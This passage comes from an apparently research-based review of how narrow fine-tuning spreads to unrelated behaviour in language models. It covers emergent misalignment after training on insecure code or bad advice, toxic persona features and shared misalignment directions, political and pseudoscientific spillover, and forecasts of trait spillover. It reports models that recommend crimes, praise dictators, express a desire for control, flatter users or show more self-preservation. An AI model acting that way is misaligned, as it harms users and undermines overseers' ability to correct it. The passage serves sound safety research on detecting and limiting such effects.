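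These shifted models could also be used to test the fine-tuning forecast directly. Their training data moved the years of historical events along with the current year. Researchers could ask the models for the dates of people and songs absent from that data, and compare the error with the size of the shift.

### Traces on unrelated text

Behaviour alone leaves open whether training added an offset along a time axis. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, provide a way to look for one. They take 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning data, run the original and the tuned model on each, and compute

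*d(j) = average of [h(tuned, j) − h(original, j)]*

where *h* is the activation in the middle layer at token *j*. They do this for the first five tokens. Anything left in the average is a change that the tuned model makes regardless of the text.

Patchscope is used to interpret the difference between the tuned and original models' activations. It inserts this difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens and records which token comes out. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top token was "Culinary". For one trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments". Adding a scaled-up difference to the tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its training data, even when the prompt asked for something else. An AI agent with access to these results did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with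 the models at identifying the general aim of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues studied 33 tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They suspect that the offset comes from a form of overfitting. When every training example shares a concept, a model can easily fit the data by adding that concept everywhere. Removing the offset made the tuned models worse on their training data but better on unrelated text, as this explanation predicts. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the offset, although in some cases the model then learned the intended content less well.

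They therefore warn that narrowly tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, such as ordinary chat training. The warning applies especially to the bird experiment, where every example has the same question and the same kind of answer. Fine-tuning on a varied archive might affect answers to unrelated questions much less. A reader of Betley and colleagues' post suggested mixing modern answers to other questions into the bird data. If the model still learned the old bird names but no longer answered other questions as if in the nineteenth century, the wider shift would be a by-product of uniform data.

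Minder and colleagues did not study the bird data, but their method could separate the explanations in an open model:

- Fit a time axis on people, songs and headlines in the original model, before any training on birds.
- Train one copy on old bird names and another on modern ones, and compute *d* for each on the same unrelated modern text.
- Subtract the second *d* from the first, which removes what any training on bird names would cause, and measure how much of the remainder lies along the time axis.
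- Remove that part while the model runs, and check whether its answers return to the present.

A speaker from a particular period probably also has a position on the time axis, so a nonzero projection onto that axis would not show that it causes the shift. The last step should therefore also test a rival direction that represents the speaker, such as the vectors for historical eras used in steering experiments. If removing the time axis does little and removing the speaker direction restores modern answers, the time axis does not cause the shift.

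The spread might also depend on how much a question resembles the training prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training leads to broader harmful behaviour. It measures how far each test prompt's activation in the original model is from the average activation of the training prompts. In all twelve settings, misaligned answers became rarer as this distance grew. If the same measure predicts which questions the bird model answers as if it were the nineteenth century, similarity to "Name a bird species" would explain at least part of the pattern without reference to time.

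Style can distort the scoring of such answers. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, reports that models trained mainly on recent text can do worse than chance when the test compares the probabilities of long answers. A wrong answer can be more probable than an authentic old one because its wording is modern. Fine-tuning on period text greatly improved a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on these tests, but some of that gain could come from style. Short factual answers, such as the number of states or a year of death, would be a safer measure.

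### Learning places from indirect data

A fine-tuned model can also infer a place that no training example names. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on distances between known cities and a city with a made-up label, and the model could then name the hidden city. This seems to conflict with the result from Park's small model, which learned distances to Atlantis but could use them only for distances. One possible reason for the difference is that the larger model already represented the hidden city, which was real, so training only had to connect a new label to it, whereas Atlantis needed a new position on the model's internal map.

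In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can describe parts of a city they weren't fine-tuned on. They extracted more than 220,000 short descriptions, such as "five-minute walk from the beach", from Airbnb listings for each of two cities, Los Angeles and London. They divided each city into a grid, with cells about 550 metres across in Los Angeles and a little over a kilometre across in London. They then withheld a random 20% of the cells and fine-tuned models to describe locations in the rest.

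The models received locations in several formats. The table shows how closely descriptions by GPT-OSS, an open model with 20 billion parameters, matched those by human hosts in Los Angeles. The measure, BERTScore, counts similar meaning as well as identical words.

| Format of the location | Locations in the training data | Withheld cells |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the grid cell | 0.513 | 0.492 |
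| Coordinates written as text | 0.558 | 0.533 |
| Continuous encoding, a list of 144 numbers | 0.556 | 0.552 |

The two better formats perform almost equally on the training locations, but performance drops much less on the withheld cells with the continuous encoding. The formula for weight changes probably explains why. When coordinates are written as text, neighbouring places can differ in several tokens and distant places can share many, so their keys need not reflect distance. The continuous encoding gives neighbouring places similar inputs, so a correction for one can carry over to the other.

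The advantage is smaller elsewhere. For Gemma 4 in London, the continuous encoding scored 0.562 on withheld cells and text scored 0.560. Generic phrases also account for a good part of every score. The version using grid numbers, which contain no information about which cells are neighbours, still scored 0.492, and descriptions drawn at random scored 0.441 on the training locations. Reusing the descriptions from the four nearest training locations scored 0.521, so the better models did more than copy. But a withheld cell usually has training cells right beside it, and filling a gap of half a kilometre is much easier than placing a missing continent, which Barenholtz's probes failed to do.

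Chu and colleagues also recovered latitude and longitude more accurately from the tuned models' activations than from those of the untuned ones. This is limited evidence of an internal map, because the models receive the location as input and a probe may just recover that input. They trained a separate model for each of the two cities, so one could test whether the effect of training on one city spreads to the other. If training on Los Angeles improves a shared map, the resulting model should also describe locations in London better than a model trained on the same listings with shuffled coordinates.

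## Value-training evidence: does a change in one domain spread to others?

For value training, the candidate axes run from harmful to helpful, from politically left to right, or from impatient to patient. If a model uses one such axis for many topics, training on one topic should move its answers on the others in the same direction.

Unlike a date, the political slant of an answer about prisons can't be looked up, so most studies use another language model, the judge, to score each answer. The scores depend on the judge's instructions, and a judge may confuse tone with content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the judge's harmfulness scores correlated at only 0.60 with human scores for 200 of the same answers.

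### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and a different group of colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how a model trained this way begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about topics other than code. The 2025 experiment was the first known case of emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions that the group had fixed in advance.

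*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as educational had this effect. The educational examples contained nearly the same code as the insecure examples that produced the effect, so the spread seems to depend on what the examples imply about the intentions behind the code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect and showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects also causes it. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice did not make the model misaligned. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so losing safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

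*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had almost finished learning the intended task, so stopping training early can sometimes keep the change narrow. In fine-tuning on medical data, early stopping avoided a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. The control with educational code is also less reliable than it first seemed. In Nadaf's runs on Qwen2.5-14B, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

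### Features and directions that datasets share

To find out what the training had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran the model on the same 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 features whose activity rose. They then steered the model with each feature and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

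The strongest feature, which they call the toxic persona, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones, whatever subject they had been trained on.

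The feature can also give an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad. But a developer has to train the model on a dataset before measuring this, so it does not forecast the dataset's effect.

Soligo and colleagues also found shared directions, but without an autoencoder. They derived each direction by comparing a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other.

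In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce such directions. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the units that make up the attention modules, by how far each pushed activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

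The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five attention heads with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. For medicine they fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, while replacing random heads in the same layers lowered them to 33.5%. The test used only nine questions, but it shows that the copies share components that affect misaligned answers, as well as similar activations.

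Researchers can build Anthropic's persona vectors without a misaligned model. They compare activations under a system prompt that asks for a trait, such as evil, with activations under a prompt that asks for its opposite. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a similar method, with five prompts for each trait and five against it. It fixes the directions before fine-tuning and tracks the model's position along them at every checkpoint.

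A developer can use such a vector *v* to score a dataset before any training:

*score = average of v·h(training answers) − average of v·h(model's own answers)*

Both averages use the original model's activations and the same questions. A positive score means that the training answers express more of the trait than the model's usual answers do, so training on them should increase the trait. The score can rank datasets by risk, but it cannot identify which domains the trait will spread to. For example, a dataset of bad medical advice gets a single score for evil, which does not distinguish between effects on answers about finance, politics or code.

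### Directions that fail to transfer

Most of the datasets behind these shared directions consist of advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested whether the agreement depends on that format, partly by rewriting the same content as code. For example, in a rewritten medical question, the user asks for a function, and the function's output contains the bad advice.

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine of misalignment directions |
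|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |

Changing only the format almost halved the cosine for medical advice. Models trained on the code versions were also, on average, about half as misaligned as those trained on the advice versions.

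The paper also tested removing directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice as it generated answers. Without any removal, 4.48% of the answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction measured in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

This can be consistent with the toxic persona feature being active after training on both code and advice. A direction found by averaging is a sum of many features, and Wang and colleagues found that different datasets raise different mixtures of them. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors. Steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors.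 So "harmful" covers several directions, and a model can move further along some than others.

### Removing directions during training

If the effects of training spread through a direction, removing that direction during training should reduce the spread. This is the idea behind concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025. Nadaf tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-14B.

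Nadaf first looked for the directions in the original model. The model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing them as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflects the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference in each of four domains, including code and sports. The sets from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones score less than 0.001.

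Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. When Nadaf instead added the directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, as the share of answers that followed the training examples fell from 90% to zero. The result therefore shows that this training needed the shared directions, but not that a model can learn to give bad advice in one domain without the change spreading to others. The two measurements are also not independent, because the judge used the same alignment scale for both.

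The effect also depended on when and where the directions were removed. Removing them only after training, while the finished model answered questions, eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Blocking weight updates along the same directions during training barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. This last experiment had fewer trainable weight matrices, so it is not exactly comparable to removing the directions from activations. Still, a direction that affects behaviour when the model runs can be a poor guide to which weight changes to block.

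### From economics to criminal justice and taste

Harmful advice is an extreme case, and most developers train on data that nobody would object to. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers that were measured in tone and factually defensible. The right-leaning answers, for example, favoured free markets and low public spending but did not mention parties or politicians. A judge then scored the model's answers on other subjects from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

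Training on right-leaning answers moved the average score by −0.186, and training on left-leaning answers moved it by +0.168. The shifts extended to criminal justice, the environment, cultural taste and everyday matters such as planning a holiday, and were largest on political subjects. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Training on balanced answers also moved the model somewhat to the right, so the topic or the academic style probably contributed.

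The size of the effect depends on the model and the measure. In Gemma 3 12B, the shifts were −0.04 after right-leaning training and +0.09 after left-leaning training. On a separate set of opinion-poll questions scored without a judge, GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to 0.07 after left-leaning training. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-trained model remained significantly shifted in all ten main categories, but the right-trained model did so in only two.

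The most extreme answers do not fit a left–right axis, even though these results look like movement along one. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 questions to draw out hard-right views and 85 to draw out hard-left views, and scored how extreme the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
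| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Right-leaning training nearly tripled the model's extremeness score on the hard-left questions, although a simple shift to the right should have lowered it. Both models may have become more likely to go along with leading questions, in addition to any shift in their politics.

A model trained to prefer classical music is also hard to place on one axis. It gave conservative answers about transgender people but moved left on the environment. Graham and colleagues suggest that their models adopt specific personas rather than becoming purely right-wing. A snobbish music professor, for example, might well hold this combination of views. If the models do adopt personas, predicting the effects of training would require identifying the persona that the data suggest.

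Some of the spread may come simply from word associations. The researchers asked the models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork. The original model chose options like "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 47% of the time. This rose to 54% after training on right-leaning economics and fell to 42% after training on left-leaning economics. Economic views should not affect these choices, so the training must have strengthened associations with the words themselves.

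### Science and pseudoscience

Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 questions about food safety. One dataset gave accurate answers, another gave pseudoscientific ones, and a third kept the accurate content but used the tone of a wellness magazine. The table shows how far each dataset moved the model towards credulous answers on other subjects, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Subject | Accurate | Accurate, wellness tone | Pseudoscientific |
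|---|---|---|---|
| Health | −0.05 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| Science | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.91 |
| Architecture | −0.19 | +0.53 | +0.71 |
| Control questions | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

Here the scores on the control questions also shifted, and after training on the wellness tone, the science scores shifted no more than the control scores. The judge was therefore probably measuring something broader than belief in pseudoscience, such as a gushing style.

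After training, the model also pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions, which makes the result harder to dismiss as style. The original model scored 0.74 for pushing back. The score fell to 0.58 after training on the accurate answers in a wellness tone and to 0.10 after training on pseudoscience. A developer who checked the wellness-tone data only for factual errors would miss the problem, because every fact in it was correct.

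### Patience

Patience is a value that involves time, since it concerns how much a model favours a later reward over an earlier one. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B chooses between earlier and later rewards, and used several methods to trace its preference mainly to layers 17 to 35. A probe at layer 26 distinguished short-term from long-term content with 99.2% accuracy.

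Steering worked best a few layers earlier. At layer 22, it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. In free text, it shifted the model from addressing immediate problems to discussing strategy, so the direction affects more than one type of output. But the main experiments used a single financial task, and the researchers leave other domains for future work. Nobody has yet shown that one direction controls patience about money, health and the environment.

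The model's choices also give reason for doubt. In one test, it chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, the model chose the larger sum about half the time, even though it would arrive too late. Its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Its activations contained the time horizon, but this information did not reliably control the decision.

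Two properties can be found in the same layers without sharing an axis. The layers that contained information about patience also contained information about how reliable a chain of reasoning had been, but along a direction at right angles to the one for patience.

The evidence above concerns steering and untrained choices. To test whether value training spreads as forecast, a researcher would reward a model for patient choices about money and then offer it choices about health or conservation. If the effect grew with the length of the delay, that would favour a shared axis over a general rule to pick the later option, as it would for a preference for older songs.

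### Forecasting from similarity

A developer can also try to forecast which questions a change will affect without assuming any value axis. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, questions farther from the training data tended to get less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between harmfulness and the distance measured before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds a possible reason: when the activations for training and test questions overlap more, training moves them in more similar directions. The first-order rule would suggest the same for questions with similar keys.

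The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because it describes averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where the correlation was strongest. Distance also did not predict how harmfulness changed when the researchers added random tokens to a question or paraphrased it.

The paper uses the same measure to argue that fine-tuning does not switch on a general evil persona. When the researchers told the original models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08. If fine-tuning had switched on the same persona, its effects should not have faded with distance either. This rules out a persona that is equally active everywhere, but not one that becomes more active when a question resembles the training data.

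### Forecasting from other models

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a rule that would hold across models. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or on flattery, with many different training settings, and measured how often the behaviour appeared in the training domain and in others. For each pair of domains, the results fell close to a line:

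*Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)*

The function *Φ⁻¹* turns a rate into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose *α* is −1 and *β* is 0.5. When the rate in the training domain rises from 50% to 84%, the rate in the other domain rises from 16% to 31%. A developer who knows *α* and *β* for medicine and home repairs could therefore estimate the rate of unsafe repair advice from the medical results alone.

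The lines fit well when all the models were included, with an R² of at least 0.9 for 14 pairs of domains. Predicting a model left out of the fitting was harder, with a median R² of 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice. From extreme sports to medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so it reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned. Changing which layers were trainable altered the slope itself. Between medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. Choosing which layers to train therefore gives developers a way to keep a change narrower without giving up the intended behaviour, although flattery spread almost completely whichever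 layers were trained. The difference in slope also fits the theoretical point that the spread depends on where the weights change.

The line is useful whether or not the model has a value axis. It summarises how far one behaviour spreads between two known domains, and using it requires first measuring that spread in other models. It cannot be used to predict what will happen to a different trait.

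### Forecasting from one trait to another

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, including cooperation, honesty, power-seeking and willingness to take risks. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured the change in all the others, which they call spillover. They then compared several ways of forecasting it.

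| Forecast based on | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |
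| The reverse effect, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

Under the first-order rule, two examples influence each other equally for a single small step. But training on spitefulness changed a model's style of reasoning far more than training on reasoning style changed its spitefulness. Nadaf found a similar imbalance between domains, where financial training raised the preference for misaligned medical answers almost five times as much as medical training did for financial ones. Differences in the number of steps or the size of the errors could explain both results. Still, developers cannot assume that a link they measure from a bad trait to a good one is equally strong in the other direction.

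Hunter and colleagues also checked whether the traits reduce to a few common factors. Three factors appeared in all three models and accounted for about half of the variation, so a single axis from bad to good would miss much of the structure. One factor combined narcissism, power-seeking and risk-taking, another ran from kindness to punitiveness, and a third combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

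It would also give some wrong forecasts. Fine-tuning on cooperation made all three models more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests, the latter by 0.84 standard deviations on average. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Some of these effects may come from hints of other traits in the training answers rather than from links inside the models, but a developer who trains on similar answers would face the same side effects.

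Much of the spillover had little to do with the trained trait. Whichever trait the researchers chose, Qwen3.5-9B tended to drift back towards the version from before its chat training, refusing fewer harmful requests and showing less care for the user. Hunter and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.58 by predicting the same average drift every time, so a forecast from a shared value axis would have to beat that figure.
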